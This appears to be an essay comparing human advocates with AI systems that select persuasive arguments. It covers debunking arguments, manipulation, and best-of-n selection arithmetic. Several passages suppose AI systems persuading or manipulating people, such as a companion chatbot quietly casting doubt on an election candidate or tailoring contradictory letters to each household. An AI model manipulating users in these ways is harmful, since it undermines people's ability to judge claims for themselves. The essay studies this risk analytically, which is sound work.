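# Human advocates and AI persuaders: is the difference one of degree or of kind?

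## The objection from human advocates and the reply to it

AI persuasion is the use of AI to change what people believe or do, usually through text that a large language model writes or conversations it has with users. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far people should trust the arguments these systems make. Much of the disagreement is about how the systems compare with human advocates, such as lawyers, campaigners and salespeople, who have always chosen arguments for their effect.

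Suppose Ana has to vote on whether her town should build a bypass, and the construction company has paid for two letters to her. A lawyer wrote one of them. He thought of six ways to make the case and sent the one he expected residents to find most persuasive. An AI system wrote the other. It generated two thousand versions, a second model predicted how much each would persuade a reader like Ana, and the system sent the version with the highest prediction. Both letters argue that the bypass will make the town safer, and Ana finds both convincing, but neither the lawyer nor the system checked whether the claim is true. Should she trust the AI's letter less than the lawyer's?

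Both letters are persuasion-optimized arguments, meaning arguments produced or selected for their expected power to convince, whether or not they are sound. The six versions in the lawyer's head and the two thousand on the company's server are candidate arguments.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument concludes that a belief or impression deserves less trust because what produced it does not track the truth. Roughly, a process tracks the truth if it would have come out differently had the facts been different. A working thermometer does this. One stuck at 20 degrees does not, and somebody who learns that it is stuck loses the reason to believe the reading even if the room happens to be at 20 degrees. Applied to the AI's letter, the argument goes like this:

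1. The AI system selected its argument for the argument's predicted power to convince Ana.
2. Selection of that sort does not track the truth. Had opponents of the bypass hired the system, it would have sent her a convincing argument that the bypass is dangerous.
3. If the process that put an argument in front of a reader does not track the truth, her impression that the argument is good deserves less trust.
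4. So Ana's impression that the AI's argument is good deserves less trust.

If the conclusion is right, the bypass could still be safe, and the letter's reasoning could even be sound. Epistemologists call a consideration like this an undercutting defeater because it removes support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief.

Ana can't judge the letter just by reading it, as she could a proof in school geometry, because she can't compare the accident figures in it with the ones it leaves out. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, makes a similar point about philosophy, which Daily Nous reported in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). Schwitzgebel thinks that readers can't assess a philosophical text entirely on its face, and that expert human authorship is evidence that the view is worth thinking about,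 stronger evidence than authorship by a language model would be.

Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, applies the debunking argument much more broadly, to beliefs that people form through argument in general. The philosopher Robin McKenna lays out the steps in a reply, *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026). Developers can train a model to persuade because people can tell when something has persuaded them, but they often can't train it for truth because the people judging its answers increasingly won't know enough. So models get better at arguing for any conclusion, including with what Deller calls infelicitous arguments, which have false conclusions or give no good reason to believe them. Once these make up a large share of the persuasive arguments in circulation, persuasiveness is no longer a sign that an argument is good.

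Deller compares this to the thermal test for diamonds, which worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a stone that also passes. The worry is therefore about how many fakes are on the market, and differs from the old sceptical thought that any belief might be mistaken. It also applies to Ana when she has no idea who wrote her letters.

### Persuasion and manipulation

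All of this can hold even if the AI's letter contains no trick. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. This includes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can scrutinise, and manipulation, which circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, and coercion as a separate category because it forcibly restricts a person's options.

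Writers use "persuasion" and "manipulation" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, treats persuasion and manipulation as distinct, so someone who deceives is not persuading. The DeepMind usage works better for comparing advocates, because it provides one word for what the lawyer and the AI system both do, whether or not they are honest.

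Ana's AI letter could well fall on the honest side of the line. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, borrows a definition from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One party rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if the first brings the change about, does so only by providing reasons, the second adopts the attitude because of recognising some of those reasons, and the first intends all of this. An AI system may have no intentions, so McKenna puts whoever deploys it in the persuader's place. If the facts in the letter are true and Ana changes her mind because of them, the construction company meets every condition. The definition does not require the company to have picked those reasons because they were the weightiest ones, or to have mentioned the reasons on the other side. An argument can thus be free of manipulation and still fall to the debunking argument.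 (The DeepMind definition is somewhat stricter. It asks for transparent goals, which a lawyer's letterhead supplies and an unsigned AI message may not.)

### The objection and the reply

The trouble is that the same reasoning seems to apply to the lawyer. Call this the overgeneralization objection:

1. The lawyer also selected his argument for its predicted power to convince, and would have argued the other side for another client.
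2. So if the debunking argument succeeds against the AI's letter, it succeeds against the lawyer's.
3. But people can reasonably believe at least some things because a lawyer, a campaigner or another advocate convinced them.
4. So the debunking argument proves too much, and something in it is wrong.

In every contested trial, two advocates argue for incompatible conclusions, at most one of which is true, yet courts still listen to them. McKenna raises the objection about intellectuals, who don't usually think of themselves as hired advocates. They too argue for incompatible conclusions, so a fairly large share of their arguments must be infelicitous, yet hardly anyone concludes that we can't learn from them. Warnings about AI also tend to borrow their imagery from human advocacy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that anyone could recruit the equivalent of an army of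 the most skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers in support of the wildest falsehoods. That comparison suggests a difference of degree, since it likens AI to a large number of human advocates.

One could accept the consequence and distrust every advocate, or discount human and AI advocates alike by whatever amount each deserves. The reply that matters most here instead says that the two letters differ in a way that bears on trust:

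1. *Search.* An AI system generates and compares far more candidate arguments than a human advocate does.
2. *Filtering.* It selects among them with a model of the audience.
3. *Limits.* Human advocates run into limits that an AI system lacks.
4. People's trust in arguments that survive their own scrutiny is reasonable only for roughly the amount of search and filtering that human advocates can manage.
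5. So the trust that is reasonable towards the lawyer's letter is not reasonable towards the AI's.

The search claim is the simplest, because the AI can try two thousand drafts where the lawyer tries six. The filtering claim needs more care, because the lawyer also has a model of his audience, which he can improve with polls and focus groups. The reply therefore works only if the AI's model is more accurate or is specific to the individual reader. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Wei Dai, who imagined a system that takes any conclusion and a target audience and returns the most convincing arguments for it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives a more commercial example: a company can't film hundreds of personalized advertisements with a celebrity, but a companion chatbot can rework one message for each person.

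The limits claim covers several kinds of limit. Human argument-production is, in McKenna's words, "slow, effortful and rate-limited". McKenna thinks the resulting scarcity is Deller's best answer to the objection, but adds that it makes the difference quantitative. People also run out of knowledge, and some balk at arguing for what they believe is false. Other limits come from outside the advocate. Burtell and Woodside point out that societies have had thousands of years to learn how humans misbehave and to contain that misbehavior with law, social norms and markets, but have no comparable experience with AI systems.

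Without the fourth premise, the AI's letter might deserve as much trust as the lawyer's, even if everything so far is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the fullest defence of that premise in a comment under Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). He argues that the human ability to recognise good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". As human brains evolved, persuaders exploited listeners and listeners got better at resisting, until the two were roughly in balance. Listeners' defences therefore match the search power of human politicians, and we should expect anything that searches much harder to break them.

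This is an evolutionary conjecture, and the same history can support a less worried view. McKenna draws on research into epistemic vigilance, the disposition to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, and suggests that there may be a limit to how persuadable people are. If so, a message that has gone through two thousand drafts may be little more persuasive than one that has gone through six.

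### Optimization strength and capability

The reply conflates optimization strength with capability. Optimization strength is how many candidate messages a persuader compares and how strictly it selects those with the best predicted effect. Capability is how good the candidates are to begin with and how accurate the persuader's model of the audience is.

Optimization can increase without any increase in capability. A company can have an old, weak language model write a hundred thousand letters about the bypass instead of a hundred, then send the one that scores highest, without improving the model or the scorer. Yudkowsky suggests that Twitter may select for ideas that "break humans" under much stronger pressure than people faced a thousand years ago, without anyone having to design those ideas. Capability can also increase on its own. If Ana asks an excellent model for an accurate account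 of the bypass and it writes a single draft, she gets far better prose and analysis than the old model could produce, but nobody has selected the draft for its effect on her.

The debunking argument depends mainly on optimization for persuasion. Greater capability would be a reason to trust a source more if it were used for accuracy, but when used for persuasion it makes the selection more effective, since a poor model of the audience gives high scores to letters that don't persuade Ana. So neither a finding that larger models persuade better nor a finding that a system compared many drafts would by itself vindicate the reply. Simon describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, with more than 42,000 participants and 19 language models, in which additional training for persuasion mattered more than model size.

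That result also shows why counting drafts is not enough. Training can do the selecting in advance, so that a model's first draft already reflects a great many earlier comparisons. The lawyer's six versions likewise reflect a career of watching juries.

Throughput, or how much text a persuader can deliver in a given time, is separate from how well that text is optimized. A company could send every household in the country a mediocre letter that nobody had optimized.

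### Three tests of a difference in kind

People already have a rough rule for dealing with advocates. They listen, look for faults in the argument, discount it for the advocate's skill and interest in the outcome, and count whatever remains in favour of the conclusion. The difference between human and AI persuaders is one of degree if AI persuaders have more of what human advocates have, so that the rule still works with a larger discount, and one of kind if the rule fails for them.

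**The evidential test** is whether finding an argument convincing is still evidence for its conclusion. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that letters like the lawyer's convince Ana 60% of the time when their conclusions are true and 30% of the time when they are false. The ratio is 2, so if she starts at even odds, finding the letter convincing should raise her confidence to about 67%. Suppose letters like the AI's convince her 90% of the time when their conclusions are true and 75% when they are false. The ratio is then 1.2, and her confidence should rise only to about 55%. Being convinced by the AI's letter is weaker evidence for its conclusion, but it is still evidence, so with these figures the difference would be one of degree.

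If the AI's letters convinced her 90% of the time whether the conclusion was true or false, the ratio would be 1 and her conviction would not be evidence either way. If they convinced her 80% of the time for true conclusions and 90% for false ones, her conviction would be evidence against the conclusion, and her confidence in it should drop to about 47%. That could happen if, say, people with weak cases paid for the heaviest optimization. Researchers can measure something close to this ratio by having persuaders argue for true and for false claims and comparing their success. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) calls the gap the "truth advantage".

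**The mechanism test** is whether AI persuades by means that people do not use. If the difference is one of degree, AI systems would change minds as people do, with evidence, argument, warmth, repetition and flattery, only more skilfully. Stafford takes this view in *Language models are persuasive*, arguing that the models cite evidence and make arguments, as anyone would, and have no magic words that unlock a citizen's mind. A difference in kind would look more like Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory that Yudkowsky uses as an analogy. Writing repeatedly to one part of a memory chip flips a bit in a neighbouring part, and an engineer who did not know the trick could read the attacking code and see no reason why it should work. A persuasive equivalent would be text that reliably changes people's minds although neither they nor an expert reading it could say what in it had that effect.

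Manipulation alone would not meet that standard, since people often manipulate each other. Counting manipulative moves also doesn't show which route led to persuasion. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of such moves did not consistently predict whether the model succeeded.

Under **the range test**, AI persuaders differ in kind from human advocates only if they are more persuasive than every human, even one with all the training and help a human could use. A difference in degree would leave some overlap: the AI might beat most people but not the best, or beat the best working alone but not the best with a research team and time to prepare. The choice of human opponent therefore matters a great deal. A 2026 contest between chatbots and seasoned campaigners, which Simon mentions, bears on this test more directly than a comparison with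 untrained volunteers.

An AI persuader could meet one of these tests and fail another. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) attributes the success of AI conversations against conspiracy theories to the facts and evidence the AI supplies. In theory, a human expert who could present the same facts just as calmly would do equally well, though most people probably could not, given the amount of information involved. The AI would then be changing beliefs in an ordinary way, but with more facts than most people could use. The range test concerns the separate question of whether a specialist with good notes could do the same.

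## Whether the reply needs a difference in kind

The conclusion of the debunking argument was only that Ana's impression deserves *less* trust, but the overgeneralization objection depends on treating debunking as all or nothing. Both letters may well deserve less trust, and readers could still believe some of what lawyers write. Besides claiming that AI is a new kind of persuader, defenders of the debunking argument can discount AI more heavily than they discount lawyers, argue that small differences add up until trust fails, or point to the checks on human advocates. Only the claim that AI can reach people by a route closed to humans needs a difference in kind from the start.

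### A larger discount

People already discount what lawyers and salespeople tell them, and they could discount AI systems by more. A commenter under *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects AI systems to end up roughly where technical advisers are now. Such advisers often overstate the threats from their own field, and politicians don't fully trust them, so they have some influence without being extremely persuasive. (The commenter makes an exception for AI that is superintelligent at persuasion or at making decisions.)

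Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explains the reasoning behind a discount of this sort with a coin. The coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and both are equally likely at the start. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. Simple arithmetic bears this out. If he picked the three tosses before seeing any results, the probability is about 89%, because each head doubles the odds. If he reports every head he saw, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is about 6%. If he wants people to think the coin favours heads, and would have named three heads whenever he had three, it is about 59%. A coin that favours heads would almost always give him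 at least three, but one that favours tails would also do so 70% of the time.

The lawyer resembles the speaker who names three heads whenever he can. Hearing from him should make Ana more confident, but much less so than if he hadn't selected his evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing anything unwelcome by saying "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." People annoyed by an opposing argument usually know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to assume that more evidence in their favour exists. Someone hearing about an issue for the first time, and from only one side, has much better reason to be careful.

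All of this requires some idea of how the speaker selects. Commenting under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asks what filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply. Most adults could give a rough answer for each, but Ana has none for an AI system, and may not know whether she is reading a first draft or the best of two thousand. Yudkowsky points out in another comment that a listener's confidence should rise while an advocate keeps making points and drop when he stops, because stopping shows that he has no more. Ana would lose that clue with a chatbot that could always produce another plausible point.

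She may not even realise that there is anything to discount. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that people become critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, but that they may not recognise one in a conversation framed as help, with a system that has no visible stake in the outcome. He adds that people may learn to distrust such conversations, as they learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century. Sometimes nobody intends to persuade. Burtell and Woodside describe how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google had never intended this, so there was no client whose interest he could have allowed for.

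Until they do, ignorance alone can make Ana's conviction worthless as evidence. Suppose she considers two possibilities equally likely: the AI's letters convince her 90% of the time when they are true and 60% when they are false, or 60% when they are true and 90% when they are false. She should then expect a letter to have a 75% chance of convincing her whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her rule for dealing with advocates fails here, even though the AI may have done nothing that a lawyer couldn't do.

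### Whether small differences add up

Gradual changes can add up to a difference in kind, as when dusk turns into night. Perhaps trust is similar, so that six drafts are harmless and two thousand are not, even though no single draft makes the difference. That nobody can name the number at which trust fails is a weak objection, because midnight is clearly dark even though no particular second separates dusk from night.

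The harder problem is that something has to change at the boundary, however blurred it is. If the likelihood ratio slides from 2 to 1.2 to 1.05, the AI's letter gets closer to worthless, and a listener who discounts properly changes her mind by less and less, but there is no change in kind. The old rule breaks only at 1. Below that, a listener who discounts the letter heavily but still counts the remainder in its favour will move in the wrong direction, though not very far.

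Human authors can bring a reader to that point too. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) recalls a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once they had a valid argument for it. Alexander thinks people are often right not to have this skill. When Alexander was young, he found Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric books on ancient history convincing, then the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He evidently found false arguments in that field as convincing as true ones, so he decided to ignore how convincing they were and keep his original opinion.

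A specialist reading the same books could presumably have told the good arguments from the bad. So the threshold depends on the reader and the subject as well as the persuader, and no single line separates lawyers from AI. An AI system might be past the threshold on the economics of road building but well short of it on whether Ana's own street is noisy.

People who answer arguments face a sharper threshold. Suppose the town newspaper can check ten claims about the bypass a day. It keeps up if campaigners make nine a day, but if they make a hundred, the backlog grows by ninety a day. After two weeks the paper is four months behind, and it won't catch up before the vote. Here a difference in degree produces a different situation through the number of claims alone, even if every claim is mediocre.

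McKenna similarly worries that a few powerful actors could afford to mass-produce arguments and so dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of reasons that people draw on when they discuss public questions. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "hypersuasion" for AI influence that goes deeper and reaches further than earlier forms, and he expects it to cause serious social and political problems. McKenna finds that alarmist, because the evidence suggests that AI is about as persuasive as people are, or somewhat more so.

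### A route closed to human advocates

People might have weaknesses that no human advocate could find, because finding them would take more attempts than anyone has time for, or closer attention to one listener than anyone can give. If so, experience with lawyers would be no guide to AI persuaders.

Maynard comes closest to describing such a route. When a person writes fluently about a difficult subject, they have usually thought about it, and being warm and attentive takes them some effort. Language models can produce fluency and warmth with almost no effort, however little information they have about the subject. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals" because they are real features of the system but don't indicate the thought or effort that they would in a person. People have learned to ignore signals that take little effort to produce, such as advertising slogans, but they can't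 see how little effort a model's fluency and warmth take.

This looks more like an old means of persuasion that has become easier to use. Con artists have always relied on fluency and charm, and an actor can read out an expert's script without understanding it. The change is in how often these cues mislead people, which is a difference of degree, even if a large one. Maynard also restricts the analysis to systems that their developers mean to be helpful, and leaves deliberate manipulation aside.

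There are some reasons to doubt that people have undiscovered weaknesses an AI could exploit. A writer quoted in *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that evolution has heavily optimized the human mind for persuasion, but not for mathematics, because persuading others has long affected people's chances of reproducing. Superhuman persuasion might therefore arrive late. The writer is unsure, since language models can already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. Evolution was also limited to methods that a human body and brain can carry out, used on the few people within earshot, so many methods may remain unexplored. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* rejects the broader claim that people have little or no control over how automated systems influence them, citing evidence on targeted advertising and on how people control their attention. But an advertisement can't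 respond to what a person says, so that evidence applies less to conversation.

If such weaknesses exist, an AI would probably need a lot of contact with people to find them. Burtell and Woodside mention an agent that learned a version of the strategy game Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. It did extremely badly against programs trained on human play, apparently because people don't play the way it did.

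An adult persuading a child offers another way to think about the gap. Ana's six-year-old son doesn't want to leave the playground, so she asks whether he would like to run to the car or hop. He picks hopping and doesn't notice that she has removed the option of staying. Any adult nearby can see the trick. Telling the boy to discount his mother's arguments by 40% wouldn't help, because he can't see that she has made one.

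The analogy supports the debunking argument in one respect. Ana used ordinary methods that an older brother could also have used, so by the mechanism test she differs from other children only in degree. Yet her son can't apply the rule that adults use for advocates. A big enough gap in skill can make the rule fail even when the persuader uses only ordinary methods.

The analogy is less helpful on whether the gap between AI and adults is that big. Ana already has abilities that the boy won't have for another ten years. She can reread the letter, sleep on it and ask a friend, and people of ordinary ability deal with brilliant lawyers all the time. Anyone using the analogy would have to show that AI outmatches the lawyer roughly as much as the lawyer outmatches a child, which is a very strong claim. The boy is also right to trust his mother, who can outwit him whenever she likes, because she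 is on his side. Advertisers are not, and many countries restrict advertising to children because teaching six-year-olds to be more sceptical would not be enough.

### Protection from the setting

Much of what protects Ana from the lawyer likewise doesn't depend on limits to his abilities. His name is on the letter, and he can lose his licence for some lies and his reputation for others. In court, an opponent would answer him. Her neighbours received the same letter, so she can discuss it with them.

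An AI system can send every household a different letter. It could tell a shopkeeper that the bypass will bring customers into town and tell the shopkeeper's neighbour that it will keep strangers out, and each letter could sound reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other. Burtell and Woodside imagine a companion chatbot that asks its user what they thought of a televised election debate, then gradually casts doubt on one of the candidates. No opponent is present, and nobody else will read the conversation. Canvassers also have private conversations on doorsteps, but they sometimes talk to journalists, and a campaign can't hold a million such conversations in an evening.

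This seems to me the simplest answer to the objection. It explains why people can learn from lawyers even though lawyers select arguments for their effect, and it requires no claim about how AI differs from a human mind. It also leads to different conclusions in different cases, as it should. For example, two AI systems arguing opposite sides before an attentive judge might deserve more trust than one lawyer writing to people who will hear from no one else.

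If the AI's letter is worse because it lacks a signature or an opponent, then the case for distrust is temporary, since legislators could require signatures and fund opponents. Burtell and Woodside consider banning persuasive AI, making AI systems identify themselves, building truthful AI, and legal remedies, and conclude that none of these would be foolproof. They also doubt that AI will be easier to control than a lawyer, even though developers can program it. An opponent also helps only if both sides can afford one, which raises McKenna's worry again about who owns the means of producing arguments.

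### Arguments that the listener can check

All four answers assume that it matters where an argument comes from. The best reason to deny this is that an argument is sound or unsound whoever produced it. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, the conclusion is true whether the author tried six versions or two thousand. On this view, someone who asks about the source is avoiding the argument.

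That is right for some arguments. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number takes a few lines, and anyone who follows each line knows the conclusion is true, even if a habitual liar wrote the proof. Nothing the liar left out could make the conclusion false. The letter about the bypass gives no such guarantee, since the accident figures it leaves out could change the verdict. So the reader must be able to check every step, and the steps together must guarantee the conclusion. Length matters too, since a reader who could in principle check three hundred steps will probably take some on trust.

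Even correct proofs can mislead if somebody chooses which ones to show. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Abram Demski identifies a mathematical problem with the usual Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence and connects it with earlier work on "trolling mathematicians". In that work, an adversary reveals correct proofs one at a time, choosing them to raise or lower a reasoner's confidence in another, unproved claim. The reasoner can check every proof and find no fault, but is misled by treating the proofs as a fair sample of what could be proved.

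The source-independence argument runs into more ordinary trouble when a listener accepts some steps because they feel right. Suppose the AI sends Ana a moral argument:

1. A town that can save lives at the cost of some inconvenience ought to do so.
2. The bypass would save about one life a year.
3. Its only cost is the inconvenience of moving twelve households.
4. So the town ought to build the bypass.

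Ana can see that the conclusion follows. She can compare step 2 with the accident records, and if that step is wrong, a few years of traffic will show it. She accepts steps 1 and 3 because they seem obvious. But "inconvenience" makes her think of roadworks and detours in step 1, while in step 3 it covers an old man losing the house he has lived in for fifty years. The system may have tried "disruption", "sacrifice" and forty other words before it chose "inconvenience".

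Ana won't learn from later events that she made a mistake. The bypass opens, accidents fall and the old man moves into a flat, but the town could still have been either right or wrong to build it. A system that forecasts traffic badly will eventually get a reputation for it, but one that argues badly about ethics may not, and Ana gets no feedback to help her decide how much to discount its arguments.

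Selection also tends to move the faults into these steps. If readers notice arithmetical errors, versions that contain them persuade fewer people and drop out, leaving the faults readers don't notice. The source-independence argument is correct about soundness, but Ana has only an impression of soundness. Where she can't check a step, the way the system chose it is evidence about how far to trust that impression.

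She can still partly check step 1 by swapping "inconvenience" for a blunter word, imagining that her own house is among the twelve, or asking somebody who opposes the bypass to describe the same facts. If the step seems right after that, she has some reason to trust it. But human moral philosophers also choose their words and thought experiments for effect, and their readers also rely on intuition. The source-independence argument therefore fails for them at the same step, and the overgeneralization objection applies again.

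### Human reasoning as advocacy

According to the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, people reason mainly to find arguments that will convince others and to evaluate the arguments others give them. This would explain why people mostly find reasons for what they already think, and settle for weak ones, but are more demanding of other people's arguments. If Mercier and Sperber are right, Ana's own thoughts about the bypass are persuasion-optimized arguments, or something close to them. By the debunking argument, she should then distrust those thoughts, along with whatever reasoning led her to accept the debunking argument.

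An argument that does this has gone wrong somewhere, most likely in the premise that selection for persuasive power does not track the truth. The other half of the theory suggests that if bad arguments had always persuaded people as well as good ones, listeners would have done better to stop listening, and arguing would have had little point. Since they kept listening, good arguments must have had some advantage. Choosing whatever will convince a discerning audience therefore favors what is true, up to a point. It would be more accurate to assume that selection for persuasion tracks the truth about as well as the audience can tell good arguments from bad.

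With that change, Ana can still trust her own reasoning to some extent, and the lawyer's letter too. Whether she can trust the AI's letter depends on how well her judgment holds up against a much harder search. The theory can't settle that, because the listeners it describes evolved among other humans. They also evolved to argue about matters such as who took the food, where mistakes tend to be discovered, and this gives little reassurance about step 1 of the moral argument. Maynard adds that listeners exercising epistemic vigilance look for reasons to doubt a message and accept it by default if they find none, so they would accept a letter that a system had revised until nothing in it raised doubt.

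AI can also help Ana persuade herself. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller warns that very persuasive systems may intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for grounds to believe what they already want to believe. If Ana wants the bypass to be safe, she no longer has to rely on reasons she came up with herself, which she might have noticed were weak. She can ask an AI system for better ones and keep asking until she is satisfied.

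## What selection from many candidates does to an argument's value as evidence

Asking an AI system for reasons until one seems good enough is a form of search, as was the construction company's choice among two thousand drafts. Machine-learning researchers call the company's method best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates the system scores. School mathematics is enough to calculate how much such a search gains and how far a reader should discount the result.

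### How much a larger search gains

Suppose the scores of individual drafts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten drafts usually scores above 0, just as the tallest of ten strangers is usually taller than average.

| Drafts compared | Average score of the best | Selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.96 |
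| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 |
| 2,000 | 3.43 | 6.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 12.82 |

The gain from each extra draft shrinks quickly. Adding ninety drafts to the first ten raises the average best score from 1.54 to 2.51, while adding 999,000 to the first thousand raises it only from 3.24 to 4.86. The AI system tried over three hundred times as many drafts as the lawyer, but its best draft scores less than three times as high.

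The last column shows how strongly the search selects, calculated as log n − (n−1)/n with natural logarithms. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Here the two distributions are the letters a writer would send with selection and without it. Picking the best of n can make the best possible letter up to n times as likely to be sent, which accounts for the log n. The formula subtracts (n−1)/n because the chosen letter usually isn't quite the best possible.

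Researchers commonly treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value as long as the writer rarely produces the same text twice. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, because the better answer nearly always turns up within a few tries. Similarly, an AI system that keeps rewording the same three points about road safety gains little from further tries.

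They also showed that the selected output beats a single fresh draft with a probability of at most n/(n+1). That limit is 86% for six drafts and 99.95% for two thousand, so the lawyer with six drafts already has most of the possible advantage over a writer who sends a first draft.

### A strong letter for a false claim

Ana cares about scores only as a guide to whether the bypass is safe. Suppose that an argument's apparent strength to her follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 1 when the claim it supports is true and 0 when the claim is false. Arguments for true claims tend to seem stronger, but the two groups overlap a great deal.

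If Ana receives one random argument of strength s, the likelihood ratio is e^(s − 1/2). An argument of strength 0.5 leaves her odds unchanged, and one of strength 1 multiplies them by about 1.65.

Now suppose a persuader writes 1,000 arguments for a false claim and sends Ana only the best, which will have a strength of about 3.24. If she thinks it is the only one written, she gets a ratio of e^2.74, or about 15 to 1 in favour of the claim. Starting from even odds, she ends up about 94% confident in the false claim.

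She should ask how likely the *best of a thousand* drafts is to have a strength of 3.24. This requires one draft to have that strength and the other 999 to be weaker. A single draft is weaker than 3.24 with probability 0.98745 if the claim is true and 0.99940 if it is false. So she has to multiply the 15 she got for a single draft by (0.98745 / 0.99940)^999, which is about 0.000006. The result is roughly 10,000 to 1 *against* the claim, because if the claim were true, the best of a thousand drafts should have had a strength close to 4.24.

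The same thing happens with ten drafts, which any lawyer could write. The best of ten for a false claim has a strength of about 1.54, which a naive reader takes as 2.8 to 1 in favour. Correcting for selection multiplies this by (0.7054 / 0.9382)^9, or about 0.077, which gives about 4.6 to 1 against. For the six drafts of Ana's lawyer, the correction changes 2.2 to 1 in favour to 3.3 to 1 against. Human advocates therefore search enough to mislead a reader who ignores selection, and the AI system only makes that reader's mistake much larger. This supports the overgeneralization objection for naive readers.

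The calculation assumes that Ana knows n. Suppose a letter of strength 3 arrives and she doesn't know who wrote it. The letter is evidence of about 10 to 1 in favour if it is the best of ten, but about 200 million to 1 against if it is the best of a thousand. The second figure isn't credible outside the model, because it depends on the bell curve holding exactly where data are scarcest. If Ana thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the letter counts about 2.7 to 1 against, although it would have been good evidence if she had known a person wrote it.

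It also assumes that the drafts are independent, but two thousand versions of one letter have a lot in common. If the correlation between any two drafts is 0.75, the best of two thousand is on average only about as strong as the best of fifteen independent ones. Counting drafts can greatly exaggerate how hard a system has searched. Another assumption is that the persuader searches equally hard whether or not the claim is true. If people with weak cases generate more drafts, a reader who assumes everyone generates the same number will be too trusting.

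### When selection helps the reader

A reader who makes the correction can learn more from a selected argument than from a random one. Under the same assumptions, a typical single argument for a true claim has a strength of 1 and favours the claim by 1.65 to 1. The best of ten arguments for a true claim typically has a strength of 2.54 and, after correction, favours the claim by 4.6 to 1. For the best of a thousand, the ratio is about 23 to 1.

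*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when this happens. One of its examples is the French competition for teaching posts, in which each candidate draws two subjects at random and chooses which to present. An examiner who knows the rule expects a better performance than on a random subject and can mark more strictly to allow for it. It is harder to tell whether the choice leaves the examiner better or worse at distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones.

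In their model, an evaluator sees a single observation, equal to the truth plus noise, knows that somebody picked it as the highest of a given number of candidates, and must then accept or reject. Selection pushes the observation up, but the evaluator can subtract that push. The observation's value as evidence therefore depends on how spread out the noise is after selection.

With normal noise, the best draw varies less as the number of candidates grows. Its standard deviation is 0.59 for ten draws and 0.35 for a thousand, so a gap of 1 between true and false claims becomes much easier to detect. The evaluator can then reject fewer true claims without accepting more false ones. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that with normal noise, as the number of candidates grows without limit, the evaluator's performance approaches that of somebody who knows the truth.

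Noise with a thicker upper tail has the opposite effect. A single draw of exponential noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of many draws has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the evaluator's decisions get worse as the search grows. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between the two cases, because picking the highest of n draws shifts the noise up by log n without changing its shape. Selection improves the evaluator's decisions if the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel, in a sense the paper makes precise, and worsens them if the tail is thicker.

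The harm from exponential noise depends on its tails falling off no faster than e^(−x). If they fell off even slightly faster, like e^(−x^1.01), a large enough search would reveal the truth. Two kinds of noise that look the same in any realistic sample can therefore have opposite effects on a reader who faces millions of drafts.

The persuader also has to pick the best of a fixed number of drafts. A persuader could instead keep writing until a draft clears a bar, then send that one. *Strategic Sample Selection* treats this as truncation and finds that it harms the evaluator even when the noise is normal. With the bar at 3, the letters sent have an average strength of 3.37 for a true claim and 3.28 for a false one, so Ana can hardly tell true claims from false ones.

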